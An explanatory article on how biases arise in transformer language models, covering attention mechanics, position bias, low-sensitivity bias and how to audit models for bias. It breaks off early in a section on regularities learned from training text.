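# Biases that pretrained language models absorb, and how to audit them from the inside

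## What bias means in a language model, and how attention works

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Given the words "The nurse said that", it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and a chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly drawing from such a list. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these probabilities by adjusting the program until they fit a very large collection of text. In the process, the model picks up tendencies that its developers did not ask for. For example, it may favour the first option in a list or associate an occupation with one gender. Researchers call both of these biases, though they can have different causes and need different tests. Auditing a model for bias means establishing that such a tendency exists and, if the auditor has access to the model's internals,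 finding the parts that produce it.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; the English–German system in that paper had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers set during training. The vectors for the input tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which is the only place where a token's vector can take in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately.

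Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, so a contribution from layer 3 is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. (Normalisation steps between the layers complicate this slightly.) After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

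Pretraining is the long first phase of training. At each step, the procedure compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The weights can absorb anything that improves the predictions, including grammar, facts, stereotypes and the habits of people who write lists. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically using example conversations and ratings of answers. Some older models learned a slightly different task. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which many studies of attention examine, fills in hidden words in a sentence using the text on both sides.

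### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector of token $i$. A head multiplies it by three matrices that training has fixed, and gets a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query works roughly like a search term and the key like an index entry. To find how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up) and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. Softmax then converts the scores for token $i$ into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

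$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

With the weights in hand, the head mixes the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, $h_i = W_O r_i$. This last step, the output projection, makes a vector of the right length to add to the residual stream. For all tokens at once, and leaving the output projection aside, Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

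$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose an attention head with four-dimensional keys is computing its output at the word "said" in "The nurse said that". The dot products below are invented, and $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2.

| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | After the mask | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
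| nurse | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| said | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| that | 6 | 3 | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The three exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. If the values for "The", "nurse" and "said" are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the mixture is about (0.33, 1.58), most of it from "nurse".

The row for "that" shows the causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not use that token as input, so before softmax the head replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Without the mask, "that" would have received 64% of the weight. Because of the mask, which BERT does not have, every position can draw on the first token but only the last position can draw on the last token.

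Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer keys tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Softmax exaggerates large differences between scores (without the division, "nurse" in the example would get a weight of 0.87). Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with large scores, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token and leave very little signal for training.

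Nothing in the formula refers to word order. Without the mask, shuffling the other words would change nothing in the mixture, since a sum comes out the same in any order. A transformer therefore needs a positional encoding, some ingredient that depends on where a token stands. The 2017 design adds to each starting vector a second vector, computed from the position alone:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{model}}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d_{model}}}\right)$$

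Here $i$ numbers the pairs of entries in the vector and $d_{model}$ is the vector's length, so each pair follows a wave with its own wavelength, from short to very long. Learned position vectors worked almost equally well. Other schemes exist, but in all of them a head's scores can depend on a token's position as well as its meaning.

The attention weights determine which tokens a head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, so a map of attention weights shows only where a head reads from. They also show that the heads' contributions add. The usual description concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies by one large matrix, which is identical to giving each head its own output matrix and summing. An auditor can therefore delete one head's contribution without changing the other heads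 in the same layer, although later layers will then receive a different input.

### Three senses of "bias"

In machine learning, "bias" has a neutral technical meaning that is much older than language models. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, explain it with blocks on a table. A learner must work out which blocks are stable after seeing a small blue cube stay put and a small red sphere roll off. "Small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but they disagree about a small blue sphere. The examples can't determine which rule is right, so whatever made the learner adopt one over the other is its inductive bias.

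Every learning method has a bias. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) points out that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data, and most of them memorise the data and fail on anything new. A method therefore has to restrict the functions it considers, enough to avoid fitting noise but not so much that it can't fit the truth. In an example from *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a method that only draws straight lines will never capture $y = x^2$, however much data it gets.

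A learned regularity is a different thing, a pattern in the training text that the model has taken up. "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a model that has absorbed this predicts better. The pairing of occupations with genders gets in by the same route. Hellström and colleagues reproduce a simple score for such patterns in a corpus. For a word $o$ and a group word $g$ from a set $G$, such as "man" and "woman",

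$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} c(o,g')}$$

where $c$ counts how often the two occur together. With two group words, any score above 1/2 counts as bias towards $g$. That threshold hides an assumption. If a corpus mentions men twice as often as women, a word with no connection to gender at all will score about 2/3 for "man", and the formula will flag it.

Finally, social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people according to their group membership. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (2021) includes negative generalisations about a group, worse performance for some groups, text that misrepresents how common a group is in the population, and denigrating language. Whether a model counts as socially biased also depends on what it is compared with. A translation system that reproduces its training data perfectly has no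 bias relative to that data but may have plenty relative to society. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) uses this example to argue that a bias measure must always have a stated reference.

In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) offer a definition broad enough to cover all of these. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define a bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that the context makes relevant. They ask anyone who alleges a bias to name the symmetry and to say whether breaking it is bad in this case, and why. This is useful to auditors because a symmetry can often be turned directly into a test, in which the auditor swaps two things whose difference shouldn't matter and checks whether the output changes.

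### The first option and the nurse

A model may pick the first option in a list more often than the content warrants. This breaks a symmetry, since reordering the options should not change which one wins. The model's answers alone are not enough to identify the cause. The tendency could be an inductive bias of the architecture, because the causal mask and the positional encoding treat early and late tokens differently even before the model is trained on any text. It could equally be a learned regularity, because people tend to put the best item first when they write lists, or it could be some of both.

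Whether this tendency is a social bias depends on the options. It is not one when the options are words such as "Paris" and "Rome", but it may become one when they are job applicants' names in alphabetical order, if surnames from some communities cluster late in the alphabet. The tendency inside the model would be the same in both uses.

Suppose a model gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" after a sentence about a nurse. The model learned this pattern, since nothing in its architecture concerns nurses. Whether the pattern is also a social bias depends on the standard of comparison and the task. Most nurses in many countries are women, so a model whose probabilities match that proportion is accurate relative to the workforce but skewed relative to equal probability. The pattern helps if the task is to predict the next word in a typical newspaper. If the task is to translate from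 a language whose pronouns do not mark gender, the model will refer to male nurses as "she". And if "he" already refers to the nurse earlier in the sentence, a model that still favors "she" is wrong by any standard.

The nurse case also shows why inductive bias and learned regularity overlap. After pretraining, developers often have the model learn from a small set of new examples, either by training it further (fine-tuning) or by putting a few examples into the prompt. Patterns learned in pretraining then influence which rule the model learns from the new examples. If a model is fine-tuned on hiring decisions in which every successful nurse happened to be both qualified and female, a rule based on qualifications and a rule based on gender both fit, and what the model absorbed earlier can influence which one it learns.

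Researchers have tested for this kind of tipping with deliberately ambiguous data. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models to classify sentences, using examples that supported a linguistic rule and a superficial one equally well. Pretraining could make a model prefer the linguistic rule, but this took a great deal of text. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put ambiguous examples into the prompts of two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 generation. When judging whether one sentence implies another, the plain model tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the version with instruction tuning, a form of post-training, tended to follow the meaning. The two models behaved alike when judging whether a text is positive or negative, and neither showed a clear preference on a dataset of online comments.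 These models are old, and the result should not be carried over to current ones, but the difference between them means that an audit of a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

### What makes a bias undesired

If learning is impossible without inductive bias, then a bias can be undesired only for a particular use. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this is true of biases built into the architecture. They replaced fixed mathematical functions inside a transformer, including softmax, with curves fitted to one task, froze the curves, and retrained the model from scratch. On exercises such as adding four-digit numbers, the altered model learned two to three times as fast as a standard one. When moved to a different exercise, many of the altered designs did worse than the standard transformer. The gains on ordinary text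 were small. They conclude that the standard design suits natural language better than computer code and is poorly suited to arithmetic-like tasks.

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019), a paper about a visualisation tool, says that transformer models "may comprise undesired inductive biases" and that it is therefore paramount to explore what their attention has learned. The paper doesn't define the phrase, but because it discusses models that have already been pretrained, the phrase most naturally covers patterns absorbed from data as well as biases built into the architecture. The paper's case study of BERT is about grammar and doesn't demonstrate an undesired bias, so the statement is a reason to look inside models, not a finding. The paper also cautions that relying on attention alone can lead to faulty interpretations.

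### Access, and the order of an audit

What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read and change the weights and internal values. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access for partial views, such as the probabilities behind an answer, and "outside-the-box" access for documentation and training data. Reading attention maps and switching off heads require white-box access, which in practice means a model with public weights or a cooperative developer.

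Black-box tests are still the minimum for an audit because they show how the actual system behaves, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues. But an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Casper and colleagues note that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases persist in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing much else.

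The order of work matters because an auditor who starts by browsing attention maps will find something that looks like prejudice. The smaller standard version of BERT has 144 heads, and larger models have many more, so a few maps will resemble almost any pattern. The following sequence is safer, with the nurse as the example.

1. State the hypothesis, including the symmetry and the use. "When a sentence leaves a nurse's gender open, this model gives 'she' more probability than 'he'; the product translates medical notes, where that produces errors."
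2. Measure the outputs on many matched pairs, inputs that differ only in the attribute under test. If no effect shows up, there is nothing yet to explain, though the effect may still exist on inputs the auditor did not try.
3. Inspect the internals for parts that respond to the difference. This step yields suspects.
4. Intervene on a suspect, for instance by setting one head's output to zero, and measure the outputs again.
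5. Run controls. Deleting some other head may shift the pronouns just as much, or the suspect head may handle pronouns in general, so that removing it damages grammar along with the stereotype.
6. Report the hypothesis, the size of the effect, the failed controls and the kind of access. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing what its authors had access to, and "we found no bias" does mean something quite different from a person who could only type in questions.

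## Biases that come from the architecture

Theory and measurement provide enough evidence for two architectural biases that an auditor should expect them in any transformer. The first is position bias, a tendency to give text more or less influence depending on where it appears in the input. The second is low-sensitivity bias, a tendency to learn functions whose output seldom changes when one part of the input changes.

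### How the first token gains influence

Within one layer, the causal mask looks almost neutral, because the last token can attend to every token before it and the mask doesn't favor the first. Early tokens gain their advantage when layers are stacked. From the second layer on, the vectors a head reads already mix information from earlier tokens. The first token contributes to every mixture, but its own vector receives nothing from other tokens because the mask lets it attend only to itself.

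Attention rollout is a way of keeping count. Write each layer's attention weights as a grid $A^{(t)}$, with a row for each token that reads and a column for each token it reads from. The product of the grids,

$$P^{(T)} = A^{(T)} A^{(T-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

gives the share of each input token in each final vector. The last row is the interesting one, because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

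Take three tokens and uniform attention, meaning that each token spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the third token's vector is one third of each token. In the second layer it becomes the average of three vectors: the first is entirely token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. Token 1's share is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61. After a third layer, the shares of the three tokens are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (rounded), although no single attention map gives the first token more weight than the others at the last position.

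*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens whatever the text. The proof assumes causal attention layers with no residual connections and with weights that stay within fixed bounds. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the influence on every token tends to 1, and the shares of all other tokens shrink exponentially. This happens because softmax can make an attention weight tiny but never exactly zero, so some influence always flows back to the first token along every path the mask permits. It stays there because the first token can attend only to itself. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it. If the mask instead lets all tokens attend to a block of opening tokens, the influence collects on that whole block rather than on the first token alone.

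Positional encodings pull the other way. One scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, so a token $x$ places back loses $mx$ for some slope $m$. In one layer this simply favours recent tokens. Over $t+1$ layers, though, information can travel from one token to another in many different sequences of hops, and the number of sequences grows with the distance. Wu and colleagues show that the total influence from $x$ places back behaves like

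$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

where the first factor counts the routes and the second is the penalty. The product peaks at roughly $x^* = t/(e^m - 1)$. With $m = 0.8$, the slope in their experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back for $t = 10$ and about 24 back for $t = 30$. A steeper penalty moves the peak towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the beginning. RoPE, a scheme that rotates queries and keys by an angle depending on position, has a similar but much weaker effect in their analysis.

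### What the residual stream changes

Deep language models do not in fact ignore everything after the first token, and Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out one obvious reason: the residual stream, in which a token keeps much of what it already had. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, put this back into the rollout. They replace each attention grid by a blend,

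$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $I$ is the grid in which every token keeps only its own vector, and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of attention in layer $t$. Setting every $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives back the attention-only theory.

An older convention sets every $\lambda_t$ to one half, which changes the results considerably in the three-token example. Each cell below gives the shares of the first, second and third tokens in the last token's vector.

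| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |

With the residual connection included, influence after three layers is U-shaped, higher at both ends of the text than in the middle. The U is gone after the fourth layer, and by the tenth the first token has 90% of the influence. So a residual connection of fixed strength can produce a U, but it only delays the collapse onto the first token. With uniform attention, the right arm of the U is just the last token, however long the text is. Spreading it over more tokens requires a positional encoding that favours recent ones.

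Herasimchyk and colleagues separate three forces in a network of ordinary depth. The causal mask moves influence towards early tokens with each added layer. A stronger residual path keeps influence where it is, which for the last position means at the end of the text. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens also moves influence towards the end. The proofs assume that, on average, later tokens draw on later positions than earlier tokens do, and measured attention in their models comes very close to this. The three forces do not always produce a U shape. A three-token counterexample in the paper satisfies the assumption but puts most of the influence in the middle, so the U shape in real models depends on how strong each force is.

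They make collapse in infinitely deep networks depend on the sum of the strengths, $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots$. If the sum is infinite, all influence ends up on the first token, but if it is finite, later tokens always keep some. Halving the strength at each layer (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) gives a sum of 1, and in the three-token example the last token then keeps about 47% of its own vector at any depth. Strengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so that network collapses. No real network has infinitely many layers, and the theorem doesn't determine which case a given 32-layer model resembles. The practical lesson is that the amount of attention mixing matters, rather than depth itself.

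The finite theory can be compared with real models. For each layer, Herasimchyk and colleagues computed the strength of attention from the lengths of three vectors,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X^{(t)} \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{Attn} \rVert - \lVert X^{(t-1)} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)} \rVert}$$

where $X^{(t-1)}$ is the residual stream before the attention output is added, $X^{(t)}$ is the stream afterwards, and Attn is the output itself. Suppose the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The new length is about 10.2 and $\lambda_t$ comes to 0.11, far below the conventional half.

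They then compared predicted and measured influence for ten models on three text collections, 30 settings in all, using passages of 256 tokens. They measured influence by how strongly the probability of the model's top next token reacts to a small change in each input vector. The error is the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the passage length. It averaged 0.62 for the attention-only rollout, 0.60 for the half-and-half rule and 0.09 for the measured strengths. In a separate test, they turned attention up or down inside six models, and the theory correctly predicted whether the early and late shares rose or fell in all 24 comparisons.

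The drop in error from 0.62 to 0.09 is impressive, but a good part of it comes from no longer putting nearly all the influence on the first token. The attention-only prediction does this, so its error of 0.62 mostly means that the average measured influence is 62% of the way through the passage. A completely flat prediction, centred at 50%, would miss by at least 0.12 and possibly not much more. The 24 interventions therefore seem to deserve more weight than the drop in error.

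How much of this comes from the architecture alone also depends on the model. For the ALiBi models, the researchers removed the content of the text from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalty. This doesn't work for RoPE models, because removing the content also removes the rotation, so for those the researchers averaged real attention over the collection. In both cases the strengths $\lambda_t$ come from trained networks, so training has already affected the balance between the forces.

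### Architecture or training data?

A U-shaped influence profile differs from the U-shaped accuracy curve usually called "lost in the middle," in which models retrieve a fact less reliably from the middle of a long input than from near either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not test retrieval, and they leave the link between influence and performance to future work.

Wu and colleagues tested retrieval in small attention-only networks that they trained themselves. Each input contained eight labelled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. When the matching item could appear anywhere in the training examples, the networks favoured early items. This preference was stronger in networks with more layers and weaker in those with positional encodings. A lost-in-the-middle curve appeared only when the matching item in training was always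 either first or last. It did not appear when the training examples favoured a single position, whether first, middle or last.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, make a stronger case for the role of training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama from scratch on two tasks from the psychology of human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model must reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally. In the running span task, it must reproduce only the last one to seven items. Models trained on free recall reached near-perfect accuracy and strongly tended to start from the first item. Models trained on the running span task were better at recalling the most recent items. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed the U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model trained on both recalled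 almost everything, but it too began its answers from either end of the list.

On this account, the preference for recent items is a sensible response to tasks in which recent items matter more. The preference for early items is harder to explain, since every position counts equally in free recall. To test whether the architecture was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, showed the early preference. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to start from any item. They also disrupted the attention layers in which the first token acted as an attention sink, a token that receives large attention weights regardless of its meaning. This removed the early preference and had almost no effect on the running span task.

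T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than reading direction, so comparing them alone can't show that the causal mask causes the effect. The recurrent network has no causal mask, which suggests that reading in order matters more broadly than the theorem about attention implies. Disrupting whole layers is also imprecise, and in free recall it lowered accuracy across the entire list.

Still, the experiments consistently show that early items gain an advantage from one-directional reading even when the training data treat all positions alike. The U-shaped accuracy curve appeared in these small-scale studies only when the training task gave extra weight to recent items, or to both ends. It is not yet clear whether ordinary text does the same. Wu and colleagues raise this question, noting that writers often put important information at the beginning and end. If ordinary text has that pattern, training would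 strengthen the bias toward early items that the architecture already creates, and the two effects would be hard to separate in a finished model.

### Position bias from layer to layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) object in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* that attention rollout does not measure what each position contributes to the prediction. They used layer conductance, which gradually changes the input from blank vectors to the real text and adds up how much each position's vector at a given layer moves the prediction. They slid a ten-word window along the text one word at a time, so that the same words passed through all ten positions. This keeps a position from looking important just because certain words tend to appear there.

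In all four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, recent positions mattered more in deeper layers. The last two of the ten positions held roughly 30 to 40% of the importance in the early layers, compared with the 20% they would hold if all positions were equal. In the final layer, the last word held nearly all of it. The preference for the beginning was small and mostly confined to early layers. The profiles were nearly the same across eight different texts and a version with the words scrambled, with correlations above 0.99. Function words such as "the" and "of" mattered more than content words close to the prediction, while content words mattered more in early positions. With 50-word windows, importance dipped in the middle.

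This seems to contradict the theory, in which added layers favour the first token, but the two methods measure different things. Rollout traces which input tokens contributed to the last position's vector. Conductance at layer 20 measures which positions' vectors at that layer still affect the output. By then the last position may already hold information from the beginning of the text. At the final layer, only the last position can affect the output, because the model computes its prediction from that position alone. The recent share therefore grows with depth partly because transformers produce their output at the last position.

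The scrambled text shows that the profile doesn't come from the passage under study. The profile could still come from the training text, since all four models had finished training.

### What position bias looks like in an audit

Position bias shows up in a model's outputs when the same content has a different effect in a different place. A model that screens twenty CVs for a recruiter may assess the tenth less well than the first or the last, whichever CV is in that position. An auditor can test for this by moving one document through all the positions and keeping everything else the same. Plotted against position, the effect may form a U or slope in one direction. Its shape can change with the length of the input, so a result at 2,000 tokens may not hold at 100,000.

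An auditor inspecting a model's internals can mistake a positional bias for something else, such as a gender bias. Suppose an attention head at the end of a sentence gives a large weight to "nurse", the second word. Before interpreting that weight as evidence about gender, the auditor needs to know how much weight the head generally gives to the second word, which can be measured on scrambled or neutral text of the same length. Switching off a single head is unlikely to remove a bias that builds up from the mask and the residual stream over many layers, although some heads may contribute more than others.

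### Sensitivity, and two functions of three bits

The second architectural bias concerns which rules a transformer tends to learn. The theory deals with strings of bits, where everything can be counted. Let $f$ be a function that assigns one of two answers to each string of $n$ bits. Its sensitivity at a string $x$ is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. Writing $x^{\oplus i}$ for $x$ with bit $i$ flipped,

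$$s(x,f) = \#\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}, \qquad as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f)$$

where $as_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity over all $2^n$ strings.

Parity is true of a bit string when its number of ones is even, and majority is true when it has more ones than zeros. The table groups the eight three-bit strings by their number of ones.

| Number of ones | Strings | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority |
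|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Flipping any bit of a three-bit string changes its parity, so parity has sensitivity 3 on every string. Majority has sensitivity 2 on 110, because flipping either 1 changes the majority to 0, while flipping the 0 changes nothing. The other five mixed strings also have sensitivity 2, and 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, so majority's average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. The gap widens quickly with length, since parity's average sensitivity is $n$ and majority's grows like $\sqrt{n}$. At 101 bits, the averages are 101 and about 8. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 at any length.

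### Why transformers find sensitive functions hard

Researchers have long observed that transformers learn majority easily and parity badly, especially on strings longer than those in training. People have constructed transformers that compute parity, but Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that such solutions are extremely fragile.

Their argument starts from the fact that attention averages. If a head spreads its attention over a long string, each bit gets a weight of around $1/n$, so flipping one bit barely moves the result. To compute parity, the network must turn that tiny movement into the opposite answer. Very large weights can do it, and so can layer normalisation, the step between layers that rescales each vector by dividing it by the spread of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero and small differences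 become huge. Hahn and Rofin call this magnification the blowup and prove a trade-off,

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Blowup}^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of heads. For parity the right-hand side keeps growing with $n$, so longer strings demand larger weights or more blowup. For majority it doesn't grow.

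But a network that magnifies the effect of a flipped bit also magnifies small errors in its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if all the weights of a parity network are nudged in a random direction, however slightly, its output on sufficiently long strings changes by about 1 in mean squared terms. With answers coded as +1 and −1, a network that always outputs 0 has the same error. Training adjusts weights in small steps towards lower error, so a solution that tolerates so little change is hard to find and hard to stay at. This sensitivity also explains the failures on long strings, since a network can be close enough to the solution for 20 bits but not for 200.

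Hahn and Rofin's experiments supported this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the solutions became more fragile as the strings grew. For majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, the fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also tested what networks learn when the training data fit more than one function. They drew random functions of ten bits, which have an average sensitivity of about 5, trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them predict the values for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was larger with fewer training examples. This tendency to learn less sensitive functions when several fit the data is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

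Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant as the input grows, and solutions remained robust at lengths around 300. So the bias applies to what a transformer computes in one pass, and a model can avoid it by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

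### How much of the space a function occupies

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study which functions a transformer can compute when all its weights are set at random, as they are at the start of training. They look at the full sensitivity profile (how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on) rather than just the average. They prove that, for long enough strings, a random transformer has probability 1 of computing a function with many low-sensitivity strings. Functions with too few strings of sensitivity 0 occupy a region of measure zero among all weight settings, like a line in a square, so random weights have probability 0 of producing one.

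Parity has no string of sensitivity 0, so it falls into such a region. So does the function that reports the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Here, "unlearnable" means that no single setting of the weights answers correctly, and by a fixed margin, at every length. In practice people test a limited range of lengths, which mostly explains why Hahn and Rofin can still count the first-bit function, whose average sensitivity is only 1, among those that transformers learn well.

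"Long enough" can mean hundreds of symbols. Kövér and colleagues put the required number of strings with sensitivity 0 at $N^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ for strings of length $N$, vectors of length $D$ and $L$ layers. With $D = 4096$ and $L = 32$, the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama, this is about $N^{59}$, which exceeds the number of all strings until $N$ reaches roughly 535, so the theorem can't apply to such a model below that length. Real implementations also add a small number to the divisor in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. However small that number is, only constant functions then meet the every-length standard.

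The empirical results are easier to generalize than the theory. Random transformers had sensitivity profiles strongly skewed towards zero, and the skew persisted after training. Transformers could reliably learn Majority, which has sensitivity 0 on very many strings. Majority is conjectured to occupy a region of positive size, but this has not been proved.

### Help or harm?

A preference for insensitive functions is often useful. A film review stays positive after a typo or a change of one adjective, so a learner with this preference needs fewer examples and fits less noise. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have bounded sensitivity. They also warn that the bias may not help in real use, and that the link between fragile solutions and poor generalisation is disputed. Teney and colleagues found that the standard design suits ordinary text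 better than arithmetic, which fits Hahn and Rofin's suggestion, though they did not study sensitivity as the cause.

This bias does harm when a single detail should decide the outcome. "The tenant may not sublet" differs from "the tenant may sublet" by one word, and a benefit rule may have five conditions and an exception that reverses the result. The bit-string experiments suggest that a model fine-tuned on a few hundred decisions will tend to learn the general pattern and miss the exceptions. An auditor should treat this extrapolation as a hypothesis to test, because the theorems concern transformers without a causal mask, in the limit of very long inputs, and describe the loss landscape rather than the course of training.

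### What low sensitivity looks like in an audit

The typical symptom is an answer that stays the same when it should change. Errors should become more common as more conditions interact and as the text gets longer, and less common when the model is allowed to write out its steps. Comparing direct answers with step-by-step answers on the same cases is therefore a quick first check. A simple cue learned from the data could produce the same symptom, so the check can't establish the cause.

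This bias can also make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose an auditor changes "he" to "she" in 500 long job applications and the model's scores don't change. The model may be treating men and women alike, or it may be responding too little to any single word. To find out which, the auditor needs pairs where an equally small change should affect the score, such as "holds a nursing licence" and "holds no nursing licence". If those scores don't change either, the unchanged scores for "he" and "she" aren't evidence of fairness.

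## Regularities absorbed from the training text

A regularity learned from the training text would change or disappear if developers trained the same architecture on different documents, whereas position bias and low-sensitivity bias would appear, in some strength, in a transformer trained on any text. Retraining on different documents is therefore, in principle, a direct test of whether a bias comes from the corpus, but it is expensive and researchers often use weaker tests. Learned regularities include stereotypes about people, such as associations between jobs and genders, but also a pull towards likely-sounding answers, trouble with names from one culture, and a tendency to treat sentence structure as a clue to the topic.

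### A pull towards probable text

Pretraining pushes a model to give high probability to the kind of text people write. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect accuracy even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One of their eleven tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding an odd sentence takes the same steps as decoding an ordinary one, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely text.

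Task frequency also mattered. Shifts of 13 are over 100 times as common in internet text as shifts of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English. It has nine words, like the right one, and its first four words have the right lengths.

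The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in four of the comparisons.

| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
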